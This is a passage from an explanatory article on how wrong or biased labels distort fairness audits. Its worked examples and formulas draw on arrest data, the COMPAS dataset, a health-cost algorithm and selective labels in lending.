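| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |

Using arrest as the label misses a larger share of reported robberies and assaults by Black offenders than by white offenders, which is the reverse of the gap for drugs. For robbery, it misses 81% of those by Black offenders and 64% of those by white offenders.

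Most of this difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of reported simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. In each place, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so across Tennessee the arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

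Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police departments may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or people in Black communities may cooperate less with the police after a history of over-policing and discrimination. The data contain too little about cooperation to tell which matters more. The effect of race was also not stable in a regression that controlled for the circumstances of each crime. When the victim was white, white offenders were typically more likely to be arrested, but this association weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. An auditor therefore can't repair the labels with a single correction for each race.

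The figures also leave out unreported crimes, so the share of all crimes that lead to an arrest is probably even lower. They count most Hispanic people as white and may include wrongful arrests.

The arrest rate per crime also differs from the error rate of a label that covers two years, because someone who commits several crimes has several chances of arrest. If each robbery carried an independent chance of arrest at the rates in the table, 36% of white offenders and 19% of Black offenders would have an arrest after one robbery. After five robberies, 89% and 65% would. The label is therefore least reliable for people who offend only once or twice.

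A label that counts any new arrest, such as the one in the COMPAS data, mixes drug offences with violent ones. The errors partly offset each other, and it is impossible to tell which group's reoffending the label understates more without knowing the mix of offences. Counting only violent arrests removes the drug offences but keeps the differences between cities. For rape, the arrest rates are nearly equal for the two races, but about three quarters of reported rapes lead to no arrest, so a tool trained on arrests would badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders of both races.

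### Health-care cost as a proxy for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a proxy label. It examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Similar tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. The programmes are for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost. The study used scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

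Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration by comparing Black and white patients with the same score, using measures of health from medical records as well as cost. At the same score, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The averages for the whole sample show how this could happen. Care for Black patients cost more per year than care for white patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but Black patients also had more active chronic conditions (1.90 compared with 1.20). That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, though the comparison is crude because some conditions cost more to treat than others. Black patients also had more emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower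 spending relative to illness to unequal access to care. Cost understates need for anyone who has trouble getting treatment, and in this sample that affected Black patients more.

An audit that used cost as the label would have missed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of bias in health datasets, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Its predictions were therefore fair with respect to the recorded label, but that was the wrong label to use. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

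The programmes are supposed to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Even a perfect measure of need might not identify them, because some very sick patients may gain less from an extra appointment than patients with fewer conditions. Testing the assumption would require evidence of how patients fare with and without the programme.

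### Human judgements stored as labels

The count of chronic conditions can also miss illness, because it includes a condition only if the patient saw a doctor who recognised it. If Black patients at the hospital had more undiagnosed illness than white patients with the same score, the real difference in health was larger than one condition. Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's opinion, although patients still have to come in for the tests.

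In a medical dataset, "no diagnosis" can mean that a doctor tested the patient and found nothing, or that nobody tested the patient. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same heart condition. Doctors order a test for 90 of the men and 60 of the women, and the test is always right. The dataset then contains wrong negative labels for 10 men and 40 women because doctors did not order the test for them.

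Hiring and promotion data contain similar judgements, such as a manager's decision or a supervisor's rating, and their errors reflect the bias of the person judging. In the six-year study of American workers described earlier, supervisors appeared to rate workers of their own ethnic group more leniently. If most supervisors in a company belong to one group, this would raise that group's ratings overall. If the supervisors were more mixed, some of the errors would cancel out.

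Asking a second person to judge the same cases can expose carelessness, but not always a shared bias. Two doctors who learned to recognise a disease from its typical symptoms in men could agree with each other and both miss it in women. A test that does not rely on their judgement is a better check, if one exists. Some labels, such as whether an online comment is toxic, have no such test, and two raters may disagree without either being mistaken.

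### Outcomes that exist only for some people

With selective labels, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are missing. For example, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call such data censored. The lender could leave out everyone it refused or guess their outcomes. Treating every refused applicant as someone who would not have repaid makes the true positive rate meaningless.

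Suppose 500 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. Here, a positive label means repayment and a positive decision means approval, so the true positive rate is the share of good borrowers who get a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay and got a loan | 400 | 200 |
| True positive rate with correct labels | 80% | 40% |
| Recorded as repaying, if refusals count as negatives | 400 | 200 |
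| True positive rate with the recorded labels | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplying factor | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The lender refuses 100 good borrowers in group A and 300 in group B. Recording them all as people who would not repay removes them from the count of good borrowers, and everyone left in that count got a loan. The approval rate for good borrowers therefore becomes 100% in both groups, which hides a difference of 40 percentage points. Leaving out the refused applicants altogether also gives 100%, because only people who got loans remain.

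Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove a formula for any method of filling in the missing labels:

recorded true positive rate = correct true positive rate × (people who would repay ÷ people labelled as repaying)

The formula works because only the denominator changes. The number of people who got a loan and repaid is the same with either set of labels, since the lender saw those outcomes. The correct rate divides that number by the number of people who would repay, while the recorded rate divides it by the number with a positive label, including refused applicants the lender guessed would repay. The factor is above 1 if the lender underestimates how many of the people it refused would have repaid, and below 1 if it overestimates.

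A prediction model can therefore reduce the error without making it equal across groups. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 of the people refused in group A would have repaid, but gives the same estimate for group B, where the correct number is 300. Group A's factor is then 1, and its recorded rate of 80% is correct. Group B has 300 positive labels instead of 500, so its factor is 1.67 and its recorded rate is 67%. The lender would see a gap of 13 points when the real one is 40. Such a model is likely to do worse for the group that the lender has refused more often, because it was trained on fewer of that group's outcomes.

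When a lender tests a new classifier on old loans, the recorded true positive rate can be misleading. Suppose the lender approved 400 of 500 good borrowers in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, and the new classifier approves 90% of the good borrowers the lender approved and 20% of those it refused. On the old loans, its true positive rate is 90% for both groups. Among all good borrowers, the rate is 76% in group A (380 of 500) and 48% in group B (240 of 500). The recorded rates are too high because the new classifier tends to refuse the same people the lender refused, and the data contain no outcomes for them.

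Valdrighi and colleagues simulated the consequences with a lending model based on American credit scores. They trained several algorithms to equalize true positive rates, using rates calculated only from approved loans. The gap between groups in those calculated rates was always zero, so the training had nothing to correct. The real gap averaged between 30 and 41 percentage points, about the same as for an algorithm that pursued profit alone (38 points). A version that estimated the missing outcomes, and approved some doubtful applicants to improve those estimates, reduced the real gap to 3 points. It also earned less. From a starting balance of 1,000 units, it averaged about 1,246 over the run, compared with 1,625 for the profit-seeking algorithm. The simulation shows that training for equal opportunity can achieve nothing if the lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have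 repaid. Because the borrowers were simulated, the figures don't establish what the change would cost a real lender.

### Mistakes in assembling the dataset

A dataset can also mislead because of which people it includes, as the COMPAS file did by containing too many reoffenders. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein explained how this happened. ProPublica collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016 and wanted to follow each defendant for two years, so everyone in the two-year file should have been assessed with COMPAS by 1 April 2014. But ProPublica kept anyone who had either two years of records or a new arrest within two years. A defendant assessed in October 2014 therefore stayed in the file only if the police arrested them again.

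This rule added 998 people, all with positive labels, so the file contained 3,251 people with a new arrest instead of 2,253. Barenstein removed the extra people and recalculated the measures for each race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
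| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change. The false negative rates could have changed but barely did, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra people and 63% of the other people with a new arrest. ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates therefore still holds after the correction.

The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's defence, which relied on similar positive predictive values. The counts in Barenstein's tables give a gap between these values of just under 4 percentage points in the original file and 6 in the corrected one. In the corrected data, about half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest. Northpointe, in its reply, and Flores and colleagues, in their rejoinder, had both used ProPublica's file without noticing the mistake.

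A smaller problem did affect the labels. ProPublica had matched COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and errors in those details sometimes linked a defendant to the wrong record. In a random sample of 400 cases, it found 15 such errors (3.75%). A defendant linked to someone else's record may have the wrong label, and removing the 998 extra people does not correct it.

### Testing a label as a measurement

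Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms discussed as algorithmic unfairness come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used for it. They propose checking for such mismatches with established tests of reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) and validity (whether those results are right). The label "new arrest within two years", used as a measure of reoffending, passes some of these tests and fails others.

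Jacobs and Wallach use test–retest reliability, which is the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the thing measured has not changed. They give the example of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a system based on pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Researchers cannot repeat two years of a defendant's life to test an arrest label this way, but the Tennessee figures suggest that the label depends heavily on location. A reported assault was about twice as likely to lead to an arrest in Nashville as in Memphis.

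Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. Face validity means the results look plausible. The arrest label probably has it, since people with a new arrest are more likely to have offended than people without one. Content validity means the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. The label does badly on this because it leaves out unsolved crimes and includes false arrests. It also treats one arrest for shoplifting the same as five for robbery. People may also disagree about what reoffending includes. ProPublica did not count arrests for missing a court hearing, but someone else reasonably could have.

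Convergent validity means agreement with other measures that have proved sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two risk tools based on arrests will probably agree with each other, which hides the fault they share. Victims' reports are a more independent check, and for violent crime they give roughly the same racial mix as arrests, but surveys of drug use and drug selling do not match the racial mix of drug arrests. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not unintentionally capture some other construct. The Seattle study is evidence that the arrest label lacks discriminant validity, because drug arrests there partly measured where the police were.

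A measure has predictive validity if it is related to other things that ought to go with the construct. Jacobs and Wallach count the measure in the health-care study as failing this test, because patients with the same predicted cost should have been about equally healthy and were not. An auditor could test the arrest label by checking whether people with a new arrest also appear more often in victims' reports, and whether this holds equally for both races. Hypothesis validity is similar, but is about whether the measure supports substantial claims about the construct, for example that people offend less as they get older. Arrest data could pass that test and still be biased by neighbourhood, because uneven policing need not change the pattern by age.

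Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that using arrests as a proxy for crime can only make racist policing worse, and they blame the proxy for the racial disparities that ProPublica found. The second claim goes further than the evidence. Different base rates in the arrest data explain most of the gap in false positive rates, but nobody has established how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing. For robbery and assault, Black offenders escape arrest more often than white offenders, which would make the recorded difference smaller than the real one.

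Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the same kind of record can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Arrest is a fairly good record of who commits murder, because police in the 16-state data made an arrest in about 70% of reported murders, whether the offender was Black or white. It is a poor record of who commits rape, because police made an arrest in only about a quarter of reported rapes.

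## How wrong labels create and hide gaps between groups

Wrong labels can create a gap between groups or hide one. The effect depends on which labels are wrong, how common positives are in each group, and whether the classifier tends to be wrong on the same cases as the labels. The arithmetic is easiest when the classifier's errors and the label errors are unrelated.

### Observed error rates as weighted averages

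Suppose that, among people in the same group with the same true label, the classifier flags those with a wrong recorded label exactly as often as those with a correct one. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It would hold if a clerk mistyped some labels at random. This assumption still allows labels to be wrong more often in one group than in another, or for positives than for negatives.

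Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, treat mislabelled data as a mixture. One of their examples is a detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays. The reactions that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays, so a pure sample of neutrons is very hard to produce, and about half of a "neutron" sample may be gamma rays. Similarly, the people a dataset records as positive are a mixture of actual positives and mislabelled negatives.

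Let a be the share of recorded positives who are really negative. The classifier flags the true positives in the mixture at its true positive rate (TPR), and the mislabelled negatives at its false positive rate (FPR). An auditor therefore observes

observed TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR

The recorded negatives are a mixture too. If b is the share of them who are really positive, then

observed FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR

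Take the classifier from the running example, which flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. If 10% of the recorded positives are really negative, its observed true positive rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

observed TPR − observed FPR = (1 − a − b) × (TPR − FPR)

If a and b add up to less than 1, which Blanchard and colleagues interpret as most labels being correct on average, the classifier looks worse at telling positives from negatives than it really is. If one group has worse labels than another, the classifier looks worse for that group.

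Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives equivalent formulas and gives an example. The older test detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 85% of those without it. When measured against the older test's results, a new test that actually detects 91% of patients with the disease appears to detect only 76%.

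The weights a and b are not the rates at which labels are wrong, because they also depend on the base rate. Suppose a dataset records a share m of the true positives as negative and a share w of the true negatives as positive. In a group with base rate p,

a = w(1 − p) / [w(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

b = mp / [mp + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

### A false gap

In the running example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 are positive. Suppose the positives are patients with a disease, and the hospital fails to diagnose 30% of those in group B. Its records then list 150 sick people as healthy. The classifier flags 120 of them, because it flags 80% of all sick people, and the audit counts those 120 correct flags as false positives.

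| | Group A | Group B, true labels | Group B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| False negatives | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| True negatives | 400 | 400 | 430 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% | 50% |

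Here b is 150/650, or 23%, so the observed false positive rate in group B is 0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 80%, or 33.8%. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier flags healthy people far more often in group B than in group A, and that a flag is much less reliable in group B. If the hospital raised group B's threshold to close the gap, it would miss more of that group's sick patients.

The auditor cannot detect the mistake from the recorded figures. The figures satisfy Chouldechova's equation exactly, and perfect labels would produce the same ones if group B had only 350 sick people and the classifier flagged 33.8% of the healthy people.

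The missed positives distort the false positive rate but leave the true positive rate correct, because everyone recorded as positive really is positive. An audit for equal opportunity alone would therefore correctly find no gap. If the hospital had instead recorded 150 healthy people in group B as sick, the false positive rate would be correct, but the true positive rate would appear to be 66% (430 of 650) and the positive predictive value 86%.

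### A hidden gap

The same missed diagnoses can also hide a real difference. Suppose the classifier still catches 80% of sick people in both groups but flags only 10 of the 500 healthy people in group B, compared with 100 of 500 in group A. The false positive rate is then 20% in group A and 2% in group B.

The hospital's records list 650 people in group B as healthy. The classifier flags 130 of them: 10 who are healthy and 120 of the 150 whom the hospital failed to diagnose. The observed false positive rate is therefore 20%, the same as in group A. The observed true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so in the audit the classifier appears to satisfy equalized odds.

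Checking predictive parity as well would mislead the auditor further. Of the 410 people flagged in group B, the records list 280 as sick, which gives a positive predictive value of 68%, compared with 80% in group A. The auditor would conclude that flags are less reliable in group B, when 98% of the flags in that group are right.

In this example, the errors hide a disadvantage for group A. If the hospital missed 30% of the sick people in group A instead, the errors could hide a disadvantage for group B. A classifier that actually flagged 20% of healthy people in group A and 33.8% in group B would then appear to flag 33.8% in both.

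Using arrest records as labels could make a gap between groups look smaller or larger. Drug arrests probably miss a larger share of white offenders, which would inflate the measured false positive rate for white defendants and make a real gap against Black defendants look smaller. Robbery arrests miss a larger share of Black offenders, which would make the gap look larger. Both conclusions assume that arrests are unrelated to the tool's score once we know who offended, which is doubtful when the score uses earlier arrests.

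### A false gap from even label noise

Even when label errors are equally common in both groups, they can create a gap in equalized odds unless the groups' base rates are also equal.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with 500 positives in A and 200 in B, and 10% of all labels are wrong at random. In group A, 50 positives are recorded as negative and 50 negatives as positive, so the group still has 500 recorded positives, but 10% of them are really negative. In group B, 20 positives are recorded as negative and 80 negatives as positive, so 80 of the 260 recorded positives (31%) are really negative.

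| | Group A, true labels | Group A, recorded labels | Group B, true labels | Group B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 74% | 80% | 61.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 26% | 20% | 21.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% | 32% | 32% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds on the correct labels, but the audit shows a gap of 12.5 percentage points in true positive rates and about 4 points in false positive rates. When positives are rare, there are more negatives to mislabel as positive and fewer actual positives to outnumber the mislabeled ones, so the same rate of labeling error lowers the observed true positive rate more.

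Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that the observed true and false positive rates depend on the base rate when labels are imperfect. Researchers often recommend these rates because they do not depend on the base rate when labels are correct. Foody simulated a classifier whose true rates stayed the same while 2%, 10% or 18% of labels were wrong. At a base rate of 10%, the weighted-average formula gives an observed true positive rate of 71% if 2% of labels are wrong, and only 50% if 10% are wrong. The false positive rate barely changes, rising from 20% to about 21% when 10% of labels are wrong.

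If both groups had 500 positives, 10% label errors would lower both true positive rates to 74% and raise both false positive rates to 26%. The classifier would look worse than it is, by the same amount in both groups. Even with equal numbers of positives, checking equal opportunity alone could mislead. If two groups had the same true positive rate but different false positive rates, their observed true positive rates would differ, because some of the cases labeled positive would actually be negatives.

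### Calibration and predictive parity under even noise

Even label noise does not have this effect on equal calibration. Take the people in one group who have a particular score, and let c be the share of them who are truly positive. The dataset correctly records a share 1 − m of those positives, and wrongly adds a share w of the negatives. The recorded share of positives at that score is therefore

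recorded share = (1 − m) × c + w × (1 − c) = w + (1 − m − w) × c

The base rate does not appear in this equation. If m, w and c are the same in both groups, the recorded shares must be equal. If m and w are the same and the recorded shares are equal, c must be equal too, unless m and w add up to 1, in which case the labels contain no information. An audit for equal calibration therefore gives the correct result under even noise. Unlike the error rates, calibration compares people who have the same score, so the mix of true positives and negatives is already the same in both groups.

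The shares of recorded positives do change. If 10% of labels are wrong, a score at which 30% of people are truly positive will have 34% recorded positives in each group, and one at which 90% are truly positive will have 82%. Scores that treat the groups alike can therefore fail the stricter version of calibration used by Kleinberg and colleagues, which requires the share to match the score.

Predictive parity works the same way, because a flag is like a single score. In the version of group B where the classifier flags 160 of the 200 positives and 40 of the 800 negatives, the positive predictive value is 80%, the same as in group A. With 10% label errors, the dataset labels 144 of those 160 positives and 4 of those 40 negatives as positive. The observed value is then 148 out of 200, or 74%, which again matches group A. If the true values differ, the observed gap is smaller than the real one.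 In the table above, a 30-point difference (80% and 50%) becomes a 24-point difference (74% and 50%).

Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove the same result for labels with any number of categories in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*. They also show that it generally fails if the error rates differ between groups. Suppose again that the hospital misses 30% of sick people in group B and none in group A. If 35% of people with a certain score have a recorded diagnosis in each group, the score looks equally calibrated. But the share who are actually sick is 35% in group A and 50% in group B, because the hospital diagnosed only 70% of B's sick people, and 70% of 50% is 35%. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a fault of this kind.

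Demographic parity does not use the labels, so label errors cannot change its result for an existing classifier, but it also does not measure whether the classifier flags the people who are really positive. Training on bad labels can still change whom the classifier flags. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) shows mathematically that even then, demographic parity can remain robust to some kinds of data bias, while equalized odds can be badly violated.

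The table gives the effect of each type of error on an audit, on the assumption that the errors are unrelated to the predictions.

| Measure | Even label noise | Some of one group's positives recorded as negative | Some of one group's negatives recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | Rates too low, especially where positives are rare | Correct | That group's rate too low |
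| Equal false positive rates | Rates too high, especially where positives are common | That group's rate too high | Correct |
| Equalized odds | Correct verdict if base rates are equal; otherwise a false or hidden gap | False or hidden gap | False or hidden gap |
| Predictive parity | Correct verdict, but gaps look smaller | That group's value too low | That group's value too high |
| Equal calibration | Correct verdict, but gaps look smaller | That group's shares of positives too low | That group's shares of positives too high |

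"Too low" and "too high" apply to a classifier that flags positives more often than negatives.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested the effect of label errors by adding them to real datasets. They used American census data and credit records, with 138,554 to 405,032 entries per dataset, and 1.82 million online comments. In each dataset, they compared the largest and smallest groups, defined by sex or race.

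In the first experiment, they kept a trained model fixed and randomly flipped between 0 and 30% of the test labels. They then measured how much this changed each group's calibration error, the mismatch between scores and the share of positives. In every dataset, the percentage change was largest in the smallest group. In one task, predicting income, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. This is compatible with the proof above, because they measured calibration error within each group and not the gap between groups. If flipping labels raises the share of positives at a given score from 30% to 34% in both groups, the calibration error changes in both, but the groups remain equally calibrated.

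In the second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues flipped training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Again the smallest groups were the most affected, and even 5% label errors could significantly change their results. Models with very many parameters were less sensitive. Training methods designed to cope with wrong labels helped the majority more than the minority. On a set of images split 70/30 into two groups, calibration in the larger group stayed good until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, while calibration in the smaller group worsened even at low error rates.

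Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a model has more trouble learning the pattern in a small group because there are fewer correct examples. That is plausible for training, but it does not explain the first experiment. Random flipping affects the same percentage of labels in small and large groups, and on average it moves a 30% share to 34% in both. The larger changes in small groups could come from chance variation, different base rates, or a lower initial calibration error, which makes any given change a larger percentage.

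They also developed a method that finds the labels most in need of checking by estimating how much changing each training label would alter a group's calibration error. Its 50 highest-ranked labels included more wrong ones than the top 50 from other methods, an improvement of 10% to 40%. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, automatically reversing the top-ranked fifth of labels and training a little longer improved calibration in every group, most of all in the smallest.

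The experiments have two main limitations. Adebayo and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, although the datasets probably contained errors already. They also flipped labels uniformly at random, so they tested random noise, not label bias. They acknowledge that real errors may do less harm than artificial ones, but real errors could also do more harm if they were concentrated in one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested that situation and found that flipping even a small proportion of a disadvantaged group's training labels could worsen the gap in true positive rates. It also found that fairly weak label bias could make it better to leave the group out of the training data.

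### When the classifier and the labels share mistakes

The formulas so far assume that label errors are unrelated to the predictions. Sherwin considers this reasonable when a new test and the older one work by different mechanisms. It is not reasonable for a classifier trained on arrest records and scored against other arrest records, because uneven policing can affect both its predictions and the labels.

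*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test that catches 80% of typhoid patients is compared with an older test that misses half of them but never gives a false alarm. The new test correctly appears to catch 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but it appears to catch 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. The calculation leaves out patients whom both tests miss, because the older test labels them healthy.

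Foody similarly finds that independent errors in the labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while label errors that correlate strongly with the classifier's own errors make it look better. In one simulation, a worthless classifier that was right half the time scored fairly high on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary of the whole two-by-two table, because 30% of the labels were wrong in the same way as the predictions.

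In the extreme case, the classifier copies the labels exactly, as the hiring classifier copied a manager's marks. It scored perfectly on equalized odds but found only 40% of the suitable women. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi observe that equalized odds loosely depends on the intuition that a perfect classifier is fair, but that one that perfectly predicts biased labels "is clearly not fair".

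This can happen even if the classifier does not copy every label. Suppose the hospital's classifier flags 80% of recorded positives and 20% of recorded negatives in each group, whatever their true labels. It could do so if it uses features that predict whether a sick person gets a diagnosis, such as how often the person sees a doctor. In group B, it flags 280 of the 350 diagnosed patients and 30 of the 150 undiagnosed ones. It therefore catches 62% of sick people in group B, compared with 80% in group A, but the audit again shows perfect equalized odds.

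The recorded two-by-two table for group B is now identical to the one in the hidden-gap example, with 280 true positives, 70 false negatives, 130 false positives and 520 true negatives. The rate of missed diagnoses is also the same, at 30%. Only the relationship between the label errors and the predictions differs.

| Group B | Label errors unrelated to the predictions | Predictions follow the recorded labels |
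|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Real true positive rate | 80% | 62% |
| Real false positive rate | 2% | 20% |

Group A's real rates are 80% and 20% in both columns. In the first column, the classifier is equally good at finding sick people in both groups but gives far fewer false alarms to healthy people in group B. In the second, it misses a larger share of sick people in group B than in group A. An auditor who knew exactly how many diagnoses the hospital had missed would still need to know which patients it had missed, or at least set bounds on the possibilities.

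The two columns also explain a disagreement about label errors that are equally common in every group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) proves that, with such errors, equalized odds on the recorded labels guarantees equalized odds on the true ones. The weighted-average formula implies that it does not. With 10% label errors and the base rates used earlier, a classifier with recorded rates of 74% and 26% in both groups would have real rates of 80% and 20% in group A, but 96% and 24% in group B.

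The proof by Wang and colleagues makes the second column's assumption that a prediction is related to the true label only through the recorded one. Anchlia and Choi point out that this is an extra assumption that may not hold. It is also hard to reconcile with the noise that Wang and colleagues describe, which is unrelated to a person's features given the true label and group. The classifier predicts from those features, so its predictions on new data would also be unrelated to the label errors, as in the first column.

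Label errors can also be more common where the classifier is right. Anchlia and Choi give an example with two groups of 100 people, each including 40 who are truly positive. The classifier flags 30 of those 40, so the real true positive rate is 75% in both groups. In one group, the dataset wrongly records 10 correctly flagged people as negative and 10 correctly unflagged people as positive. The group still has 40 recorded positives, so its base rate does not reveal the errors, but the classifier flags only 20 of them and its true positive rate appears to be 50%. The rate would have appeared to be 60% if the same number of errors had been unrelated to the predictions. Different errors in the other group make its rate appear to be 64%, so the audit finds a 14-point gap that does not exist.

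Anchlia and Choi also audited classifiers on three simulated datasets in which the label errors depended on the group. For a model trained on the correct labels, the real gaps in true positive rates averaged 20, 11 and 13 percentage points, but the gaps measured with the biased labels were only 4, 4 and 5 points. Measuring with the biased labels also understated the gap for the three other training methods, though sometimes by less than a point. These results depend on the kind of bias built into the simulation, so they do not show that real audits usually understate gaps.

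## What an audit can conclude when the labels are in doubt

An auditor who knows only how many diagnoses the hospital missed in group B cannot tell which column of the last table is correct, but can still work out a range for the real error rates. In group B, the classifier flagged 280 of the 350 patients with a diagnosis and 130 of the 650 people recorded as healthy. Those 650 include the 150 sick people the hospital missed.

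If the classifier flagged none of the missed patients, it caught 280 of the 500 sick people (56%) and wrongly flagged 130 of the 500 healthy people (26%). If all 130 of those flags went to missed patients, it caught 410 sick people (82%) and wrongly flagged nobody. The true positive rate is therefore between 56% and 82%, and the false positive rate is between 0% and 26%. Group A's rates are 80% and 20%, so the auditor cannot tell which group the classifier treats worse, but can rule out that group B's false positive rate is more than 6 percentage points above group A's.

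### Bounds on the error rates of COMPAS

Statisticians call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis. It replaces a single estimate with a range and shows how the range widens as the assumed error grows. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato and colleagues developed one for tools that predict reoffending but are trained on arrest data. They call people who reoffended without being arrested "hidden recidivists".

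Let α be the share of a group who are hidden recidivists. It has two parts: α₁ is the share whom the tool flagged, and α₀ is the share whom it did not flag. The auditor starts with the recorded table, in which each p is a share of the whole group:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | p₁₁ | p₁₀ |
| No new arrest | p₀₁ | p₀₀ |

Moving the hidden recidivists to the row where they belong gives the true table:

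| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | p₁₁ + α₁ | p₁₀ + α₀ |
| Did not reoffend | p₀₁ − α₁ | p₀₀ − α₀ |

The true rates follow from the second table:

true FPR = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

true FNR = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

true PPV = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Once the auditor assumes a value for α, the only unknown is how it divides into α₁ and α₀. The extreme cases are that the tool flagged all of the hidden recidivists or none of them, and these give the bounds:

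(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

recorded PPV ≤ true PPV ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The bounds apply as long as α is no larger than either p₀₁ or p₀₀, since the tool cannot have flagged more hidden recidivists than it flagged people with no arrest.

Fogliato and colleagues applied the bounds to a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates are only a by-product of unequal reoffending rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If the two groups really reoffended equally often, and the 12-point difference consists of white reoffenders whom the police did not catch, then α is 0.12 for white defendants, which corresponds to about 295 of the 2,454. The table shows the formulas applied to ProPublica's counts.

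| | White, recorded | White, if COMPAS flagged all 295 | White, if it flagged 154 | White, if it flagged none | Black, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% | 16% | 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% | 48% | 60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 94% | 77% | 59% | 63% |

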